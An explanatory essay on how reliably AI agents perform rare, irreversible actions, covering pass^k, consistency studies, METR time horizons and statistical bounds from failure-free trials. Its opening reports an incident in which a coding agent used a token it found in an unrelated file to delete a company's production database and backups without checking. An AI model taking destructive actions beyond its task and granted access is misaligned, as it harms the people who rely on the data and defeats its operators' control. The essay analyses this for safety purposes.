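# How reliably AI agents perform rare actions that decide the outcome

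## What makes an action rare and decisive

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or send messages. Most of its steps are small and repeatable, like opening a file, running a test, reading the error message and trying again. A few actions, such as deleting a live database, sending an irreversible payment or firing a landing engine, are rare, allow no second chance and largely determine how the task turns out. Engineers have long had to judge how people and conventional machines will perform such actions. Agents now take some of them too, sometimes without being asked.

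That happened on Friday 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system in which developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to give commands to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could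 also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. The volume turned out to hold both the production data (the live data that customers depend on) and the volume's own backups, and the command deleted all of it in nine seconds.

When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This fits the rest of Crane's account of what the agent did and failed to do, but it is weaker evidence of why, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to his question.

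Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost, mostly because they cover events up to different days. In his first post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that he had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, likewise lists "significant data loss". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, later reported that the company had recovered the database and that the customer was running again "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, he and Railway's chief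 executive both said the data was restored 30 minutes after they made contact. The harm was therefore a weekend of disorder, with renters arriving on Saturday to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, rather than the permanent loss of three months of data.

Nobody at PocketOS could have counted on this. The rescue came from disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread, another customer begged for any restore point from before the evening of 13 April, and an employee replied that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. (Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on such deletions, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026).)

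### Three conditions, and some cases that strain them

A decisive action is one that arises rarely, allows no retry, and largely determines the outcome by whether it succeeds. An action allows no retry if no one could rely on being able to undo it at the time of the call. The PocketOS deletion was decisive by this standard, although the data was later recovered.

Retrying an action is close to undoing it, but different. A spacecraft that misses its landing burn has crashed and cannot try again. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard in the same month had 48 hours to restore it. That deletion could be alarming and take time to reverse, but it was not decisive, while the same deletion through the API was. Whether an action is decisive therefore depends on the system around it as much as on the action, so a list of dangerous commands will not pick out the right cases.

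To count as rare and decisive, an action must be seldom performed and have serious consequences. An agent that sends a farewell message to a retiring employee does something it may never do again and cannot take back, but the company carries on as before even if the message is clumsy. A car's automatic brakes can fail fatally, and the collision cannot be undone, but cars brake so often that their makers can count the failures, find the causes and correct them. Automatic braking may demand more care than a rare and decisive action, but it poses a different problem because there is soon plenty of evidence about how reliable it is.

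How rare an action is also depends on whether we count one user's cases or everyone's. For PocketOS the deletion was a single event, but such events recur across all users of coding agents. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Pooling cases across users gives more evidence if the cases are alike, but a deleted folder on one machine may be weak evidence about a hosted database on another.

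A decisive action is hardest to spot when it is one step in a long routine task. The PocketOS agent that deleted a database had been given a different job, one the company would have classed as harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers looked at single steps rather than whole tasks. They sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from customers' traffic and had Claude classify them. About 0.8 per cent, or some 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

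Decisive actions could be more or less common than that figure suggests. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which will seldom decide an outcome, so the figure may be too high. But the classifier may also have missed some decisive actions, since it saw each call in isolation and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. According to its own explanation, the PocketOS agent mistook a production volume for a staging volume, and a classifier reading the same command might make the same mistake.

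### Doing the wrong thing and missing the right one

At PocketOS, an agent took an action it should not have taken. An agent can also fail by botching or omitting a required action, as when it starts a landing burn two seconds late or never triggers an emergency shutdown. Both are failures at a decisive action, but the occasions for them arise in different places.

Engineers know in advance when and where a landing burn will happen, so they can rehearse it in simulation and ask how likely the system is to fail at it. A wrongful deletion, by contrast, can happen at any step where the agent is able to delete something. There may be thousands of these steps a day, and almost all of them pass without anyone noticing that a wrongful deletion was possible.

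Precautions against one kind of failure can cause the other. Cursor's rules, as the agent quoted them, forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. If the agent had applied the same principle to the database, it would have stopped and asked. But an agent in charge of an emergency shutdown that stopped to ask might not get a reply in time to prevent a fire. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow, which suits a hosting company but not a lander. For some actions both errors are possible but one is far more harmful, as when an unnecessary shutdown loses a day's production and a missed one may destroy the plant.

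### When average behaviour is enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. A developer can tolerate individual mistakes in such a situation, because people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it.

Under this condition, nobody has to foresee the tricky cases. The system encounters them in use and gets some wrong, the developer trains it on those cases, and its behaviour improves. If the world changes and the system starts receiving unfamiliar inputs, its performance drops for a while and then recovers. The drop does little harm because each decision made during it has low stakes.

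Christiano also states the condition mathematically. Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the largest difference in expected value between two possible outputs for any one decision, assuming the system behaves well afterward. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before the developer can use the data from one decision in a later one. The goal is for the system to finish within ρ × k × √T of what a well-behaved model would have achieved, up to a constant factor.

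Because the permitted shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. Suppose a system's worst single decision costs one dollar and the delay is 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the permitted shortfall is 1 × 100 × 1,000, or 100,000 dollars, which is ten cents a decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is a million dollars, or one cent a decision. A developer who cares only about the average can wait for it to fall, even though the total keeps growing.

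Christiano's argument that training can reach this goal is partly heuristic. The standard proof requires a convex loss function, roughly an error surface with a single valley, which neural networks do not have. It also assumes that the developer can work out how good each output was, which may take years in practice. Christiano acknowledges both limitations. He also does not claim that low stakes make a system safe, since things can go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that no one understands.

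In the high-stakes case, one or a few decisions can do unacceptable harm. Much of the argument still holds, because the developer can discover an error and retrain the system, and the next version may never repeat it. But it no longer follows that the errors made before retraining do little harm. If a single decision can destroy an imaginary company worth ten million dollars, ρ in the formula rises from one dollar to ten million. The permitted shortfall over a million decisions is then a trillion dollars, so a system could meet that target and still ruin the company many times over.

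Rarity makes the problem worse because retraining needs examples. If the decisive situation has not yet occurred, the developer has no data from it, and the first informative example may be the disaster itself. Whether examples from milder situations can substitute is disputed.

The same event can be low-stakes for one party and high-stakes for another. For a company that sells an agent to many customers, one lost database is a regrettable error among many, and the company can learn from it. For PocketOS, the business depended on that database. A vendor can therefore accurately report a good average, but a customer still needs to know the risk to its own business.

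### Agents, trials and probabilities

An agent such as Cursor is built around a language model, which takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a word or a piece of one. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the model writes a tool call, a program called a harness carries it out and returns the result as more text, and the model continues from there. At PocketOS, the model produced a line of text that led to a deletion because the harness ran it and Railway's system accepted the access token.

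The same agent can act differently on the same task because software picks its tokens partly at random. At the same point in the task, the agent may ask the user a question in one run and issue a command in another. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so a small difference near the start can lead to quite different endings. Tools can also return different results from run to run, which adds to the variation.

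Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms for testing agents. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the agent's writing and tool use, and the outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. The outcome is what matters for decisive actions, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A test also measures the model and the harness together, so a result for one pairing may not hold with a different harness.

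The failure probability is the chance that the agent fails on one occasion that calls for the action. If the right course is to leave something alone, an occasion is any point at which the agent could have done harm by acting. The share of failures in a test can differ from this probability. Agents with failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 will both usually get through 100 trials without a mistake.

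The chance that two trials both succeed equals the product of their individual chances only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the other. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of trials. If the trials are independent and each has the same odds, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 per cent. If the agent instead always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, the chance of three successes on a randomly chosen task is 75 per cent, because the second and third attempts repeat the result of the first.

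The chance of at least one failure also rises with the number of occasions, because the probabilities of success multiply. If each of n independent occasions has a failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, a lander that makes one burn has a 0.01 per cent risk of failure, which most mission planners would accept. An agent that passes 10,000 points at which it could wrongly delete something has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

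Failures that seem independent often share a cause. Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its database in a given year and the same chance of losing its backup. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If the backup sits in the same volume as the database, whatever deletes one deletes the other, and the chance of losing both is 1 in 1,000. Failures that tend to occur together because they share a cause are called correlated failures. PocketOS had a second pair of them. Crane complains that Cursor's built-in rules and his own project's rules failed at the same moment, but both were instructions to the same model, and nothing outside the model enforced either.

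## Why average success does not show reliability

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks many times, and both average 90 per cent. Agent A always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other ten, while Agent B has a 90 per cent chance of solving each task on every attempt. A leaderboard that lists one success rate per agent would rank them equally.

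Two further measures, pass@k and pass^k, distinguish the two agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Testers average both over the tasks. With eight attempts, agent A scores 90 per cent on both measures, because repeating a task never changes its result. Agent B's pass@8 is almost exactly 100 per cent, because it misses a task only if it fails eight times in a row. Its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 per cent.

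Pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer does by running the tests on each patch an agent proposes. A decisive action allows only one attempt, so a high pass@k doesn't show that the agent is likely to succeed. Pass^k also doesn't show how likely a single run is to fail. If a company draws one of the 100 tasks at random and runs it once, either agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing, whatever its pass^8. But a rehearsal is more useful with agent A. If the company first tries its own task in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm, a single run with agent A shows how the real one will end. After a successful rehearsal with agent B, the real run still has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

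### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Testers have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. Given n runs, the standard estimator is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing agents on simulated customers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs out of ten, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. The estimated pass@8 from the same runs is 100 per cent.

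Agarwal and colleagues take the 2.2 per cent to be the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but ten runs cannot support that estimate. If the agent's true success rate were 80 per cent and the runs were independent, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.8 to the eighth power, or 16.8 per cent, which is more than seven times as high.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The standard estimator is unbiased, so its average over many batches of runs approaches the true value, but its possible values are far apart. With ten runs, ten successes give an estimate of 100 per cent, nine give 20 per cent, eight give 2.2 per cent and fewer give zero. For an agent whose true rate is 80 per cent, these estimates average 16.8 per cent, but no single batch produces that number. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives a smoother estimate that is too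 high on average, because lucky batches raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. The standard estimator therefore works well for a benchmark with many tasks, but for one task and ten runs, neither estimate is very trustworthy.

The problem remains with 16 runs. Agarwal and colleagues had a customer-support agent check whether simulated customers were eligible for a refund, and repeated the task 16 times with each type of customer. The agent's success rate was between 88 and 94 per cent, but its estimated pass^8, the share of possible sets of eight runs with no failures, was between 23 and 50 per cent. That whole range comes from one extra failed run, because the estimate falls from 50 to 23 per cent when the number of failures in 16 runs rises from one to two.

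### What happens when real agents repeat a task

Researchers introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. It measures how often an agent succeeds in all of k trials at the same task. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports that agents with a single-run success rate of 60 per cent succeeded in every one of several trials only 25 per cent of the time. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still show such a gap.

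In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, a strong agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent in all ten. So on about 42 per cent of tasks, the agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

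Real agents lie between agent A and agent B. In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average success rate of 70 per cent and succeeded in all three attempts on 61 per cent of tasks. With the same average, an agent like A would have succeeded in all three attempts on 70 per cent of tasks, and one like B on 35 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, reports a similar mixture on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, across the models in METR's data, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

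Randomness in the choice of tokens explains only part of the inconsistency. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller models by making the computation repeatable and setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. Two models became more consistent, but the third became less so, and its pass^3 fell from 22 to 17 per cent. All three still did worse when they had to succeed three times rather than once. Factors outside the model also contributed, as purely cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61 to 56 per cent.

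Vague instructions mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state the criteria for success explicitly, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45 to 58 per cent and Claude's from 61 to 67. Some of the agents' apparent unreliability therefore came from the users' instructions, since an agent can interpret an ambiguous instruction differently on each run. However, the researchers took the clearer wording from the script that graded the task, and few users could write down in advance exactly how someone will judge the result. Kimi 2.5 gained most from up to five retries with feedback from a simulated user, which raised its pass^3 from 36 to 63 per cent, but an agent can't use feedback to retry a decisive action.

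### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest attempt to measure what average success leaves out is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it copes when a tool fails or a user words the request differently. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

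The researchers divided these dimensions into twelve metrics and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA they used the 165 tasks in the validation set, which call for web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench they used 26 airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and may change bookings or issue refunds. Every agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with 20 per cent probability, and changed the names and formats of the data. They also asked each agent, after it finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded.

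Their score for consistency of outcome on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Agent A would score 1 overall and agent B, given enough runs, 0.64. With only five runs, the score somewhat overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of zero, because short series of runs often have lopsided results.

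This formula replaced a faulty one that gave a task zero if its five runs disagreed at all. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reported a range of 30 to 75 per cent in *New Paper*, a newsletter post about the draft. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the corrected scores and newer models, the range is 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if a single run deviated on one task in five and all runs agreed on the rest. That may be good enough for drafting emails, but a reactor's shutdown system would need to be far more consistent.

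A consistent agent can still fail most of its tasks, so a buyer needs to know both its success rate and its consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 16.7 per cent of its tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, mostly because it failed the same tasks each time.

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the combined reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

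The results on confidence are the most relevant to decisive actions. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks on which it claims 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success carries a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination, for example if it always claims 90 per cent confidence and succeeds nine times in ten.

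Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which solved 80 per cent of tasks, has a discrimination score of 0.54. A company that wants its agent to stop and ask before a fatal mistake needs discrimination, because good calibration does not identify when to stop. Even a good discrimination score would not show that an agent can stop in time, because the agents in this study rated their confidence after finishing the task. A warning is useless once the database is gone, and an agent's confidence before an action may be better or worse informed than its confidence afterwards.

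Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score, which averages the other three dimensions. They argue that severe violations are rare, so an average would hide the 1% of cases where an agent does catastrophic harm. They treat any worsening in safety as a separate constraint. This is sensible, but the safety score is also an average. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the mean severity of those violations, where the worst severity counts as 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that did the worst kind of harm in one task out of 100, and no harm in the rest, would score 0.99. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. A reader who cares about decisive actions would still need to look up each severe case.

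### Would a high enough average be enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that autonomous work in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They are answering the objection that people could perhaps tolerate an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time, even if its failures are unpredictable. The objection does hold at the limit, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. But they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for the accuracy required, and they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They acknowledge that a linear extrapolation of their own reliability scores would reach 100 per cent in about three years, but they do not believe progress will be linear.

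The range of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent is their judgement, not the result of a calculation. The reliability needed depends on the stakes and on how often the decisive action occurs. A company that faces one such action a year might accept a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a vendor whose customers together face 10,000 such actions a year should expect about ten disasters a year.

Whatever the right threshold is, today's benchmarks could hardly show that an agent had reached it. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but the Princeton researchers used only 26 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. If all 24 had rejected correct work, a faultless agent would have scored 52 per cent. In general, when a share e of the tasks rejects correct results, no agent can earn a success rate above 1 − e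 by doing the work correctly. One such task among the remaining 26 would limit a faultless agent to 96 per cent, and a benchmark that is to register 99.9 per cent can contain at most one in 1,000.

Wrong answer keys distort the other measures too. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was higher and calibration markedly better on the clean airline tasks than on the full set. When the key was wrong, an agent that solved a task and confidently said so looked overconfident. Consistency did not improve reliably, plausibly because faulty tasks can shift it in either direction. An agent that gives the same correct answer on every run will fail every time if the key is wrong, so it looks perfectly consistent, whereas an ambiguous task can make a careful agent look erratic.

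Other faults raise scores by helping agents find the answers. The Princeton researchers found and fixed three of these while auditing their set-up for GAIA. One file in a directory open to the agent contained the correct answer, some file paths included the benchmark's name, and public websites hosted copies of the answers, which agents visited in many cases. The researchers also found that the agent had been failing every task with a certain type of spreadsheet file because a software component was missing. At failure rates around 1 in 1,000, faults like these would affect the score far more than the agent's own mistakes.

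### Extrapolating from time horizons

If nobody can measure a 99.9 per cent success rate directly, one option is to extrapolate from success rates that are easier to measure. METR's time horizons are the best-known starting point. METR establishes how long human experts need for each of its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80 per cent. Both horizons refer to human working time, and the agent is often several times faster.

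METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be far more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices in the analysis.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents have a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of human working time. This would make sense if a long task were a chain of small ones, all of which had to succeed, and if agents seldom recovered from a mistake. Under a constant hazard, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2 to the power −t/T, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate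 p is T × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50 per cent horizon, the 90 per cent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth.

When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio was 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Ord's formula predicts, given the noise. Later models have fitted the formula less well. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

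METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, with results generally within the earlier margins of error, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the analysis. The misfit also appears in the newer data. When Zhao refitted the curves, nine of the ten leading models had an 80 per cent horizon that was at most a quarter of their 50 per cent horizon.

A moderate misfit at 80 per cent success becomes enormous at the higher success rates that decisive actions require. The table extrapolates from the Opus 4.5 figures using Ord's formula and, separately, a METR-style curve drawn through both horizons.

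| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Neither bottom row is credible, because a tenth of a second of human work is too short to be a task and METR has no data near that end of the curve. The two columns show how little a 50 per cent horizon constrains the failure probability at high reliability.

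*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew Ord's earlier model, in which the hazard, an agent's chance of failing at each moment if it has not failed already, was constant. Fergus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible model to the same kind of data and found that the hazard fell as a task went on. If this is right, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first supposed, but worse on short ones, the only tasks on which they could be highly reliable.

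Zhao objects that the curve cannot support that conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of ten hours. The agent fails many short tasks, nearly all of them from the hard half. It fails almost all the long hard tasks but still often completes the long easy ones, so the combined curve flattens. The 50 per cent horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon about 20, a ratio of 0.21. The hazard appears to decline, although it is constant in every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

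Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of an equally demanding two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. If the hazard rises during a task, success in the single long run is less likely. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and did not find clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the comparison suggested a rising hazard.

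That result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that a long task is like a short one continued. In the newer data, the result also disappeared when Zhao separated the tasks on which METR had timed people from those for which it had only estimated the time. Many decisive actions come at the end of a long job, such as the final transfer after a day of reconciling accounts, so it matters whether an agent becomes more or less likely to make a mistake as a task goes on. That question remains unsettled.

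### One bad step among 201

Even a trustworthy average of 99.9 per cent would not show which steps fail. Suppose an agent does a job in 201 steps. It always succeeds at 200 routine steps but fails one time in five at the remaining step, such as deleting an old database after its contents have moved to a new one. Its average success per step is 200.8 divided by 201, or 99.9 per cent. Another agent would have the same average if it failed at each of the 201 steps with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

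The two agents have similar overall failure rates, with something going wrong in 20 per cent of the first agent's jobs and 18 per cent of the second's. They differ in how many of those failures can be repaired. If an agent can notice and repeat a failed routine step, but cannot repeat the deletion, then the first agent ruins one job in five and the second ruins one in 1,000.

The fault is even harder to see when the decisive step is rare. If only one job in 100 includes the deletion, the first agent completes 99.8 per cent of all jobs, so its success rate on whole jobs also looks excellent. A tester who counted deletions separately would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in ten independent trials. If the tester pooled those ten trials with the 2,000 routine steps around them, the result would typically be two failures in 2,010 steps.

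## What a record without failures proves

Suppose the tester does count the deletions separately, runs ten of them and sees no failures. An agent that fails one time in five would still pass all ten 11 per cent of the time, so the record makes a failure rate that high less likely but does not rule it out.

The upper bound is the highest failure probability consistent with the record at a given confidence level. If an agent fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent, or (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For ten trials without a failure, the bound is 26 per cent.

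For longer records, the bound is about 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well above about 30 trials. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the failure probability could still be as high as 1 per cent.

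The same reasoning gives the number of trials a tester needs:

| Reliability to show | Highest failure probability allowed | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 474,385 |

Each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as many failure-free trials to demonstrate. The Princeton researchers' range for autonomous high-stakes work, 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, would take between 3,000 and 300,000 such trials. Even if all 130 runs in their airline test were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure probability as high as 2.3 per cent.

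One failure raises the upper bound on the failure probability from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. A tester who plans 299 trials and sees one failure can therefore claim only that the failure probability is below 1.6 per cent. If the tester decides only after seeing the failure to extend the test to 473 trials, an agent can pass with either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473. An agent with a true failure probability of 1 per cent then passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

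Developers usually repair a fault when they find it, and the old record then no longer describes the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. In their view, only a long period without failures after the repair can restore confidence. The same applies when a vendor replaces the model inside an agent.

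The 95 per cent confidence level means that 299 trials would expose an agent with a 1 per cent failure probability about 95 per cent of the time. If 20 companies each test such an agent, about one will record no failures. That company can advertise 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, and a buyer who never hears of the other 19 tests has no way to discount the claim.

### A thousand runs of a hundred tasks

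The rule of three assumes independent trials, but testers often run the same task several times because writing new tasks is expensive. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each and never fails. If the 1,000 trials were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3 per cent. But if an agent that succeeds once at a task tends to succeed again, repeat runs of that task add little evidence.

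Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-task correlation, ρ. When ρ is 0, repeating a task is as informative as running a new one, and when ρ is 1, the repeat adds nothing. If N trials consist of m runs of each task, the correlation multiplies the variance of the average result by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The trials are then only as precise as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is called the effective number of trials. For 1,000 trials with ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 180, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 1.6 per cent.

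Repeating the same tasks more times adds little evidence. Running each of the 100 tasks 100 times gives 10,000 runs, but these count as only 198 independent runs, and no number of repeats can raise that figure above 200. A tester who can do 1,000 runs learns far more from running 1,000 different tasks once each than from repeating a smaller set.

A correlation of 0.5 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on the computer tasks described earlier imply a correlation of about 0.7, under a standard model in which every task has its own success rate. Rare and disastrous failures may be more or less correlated than ordinary ones, but a clean record can't show which, because correlation can't be estimated when every trial has the same result.

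Because of this, and because the formula comes from the variance of an average, 180 is only a rough guide. It is safer to say that the upper bound lies between 0.3 per cent, if repeats are fully independent, and 3 per cent, if they add no information. Even this range assumes that the 100 tasks are independent of one another, which they may not be if one person wrote them all from the same template. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions.

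### How likely is the next failure?

Someone about to authorise a single deletion wants to know how likely it is to go wrong, and an upper bound does not answer this. A Bayesian analysis does, but it needs a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible failure probability was before the test.

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the rule of succession by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any trials. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next one succeeds is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ. These averages are 1/(n + 2) and 1/(n + 1), so the chance of success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 299 clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is therefore 1 in 301, about a third of the upper bound. The two figures are compatible because the bound is the highest value of p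 that is still plausible, while the rule of succession averages over all values.

The rule also implies that after n clean trials, there is only about an even chance that the next n will be clean too. Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent for software that runs continuously. If the observer had no useful beliefs beforehand, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

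Laplace's prior assigns a 50% probability to the agent failing more than half the time, which is a strange assumption about an agent that anybody would consider using. A more experienced assessor might start with an expected failure probability of 1 in 1,000, with as much confidence as 998 earlier trials without a failure would justify. After 299 more such trials, the estimate falls only to 1 in 1,299.

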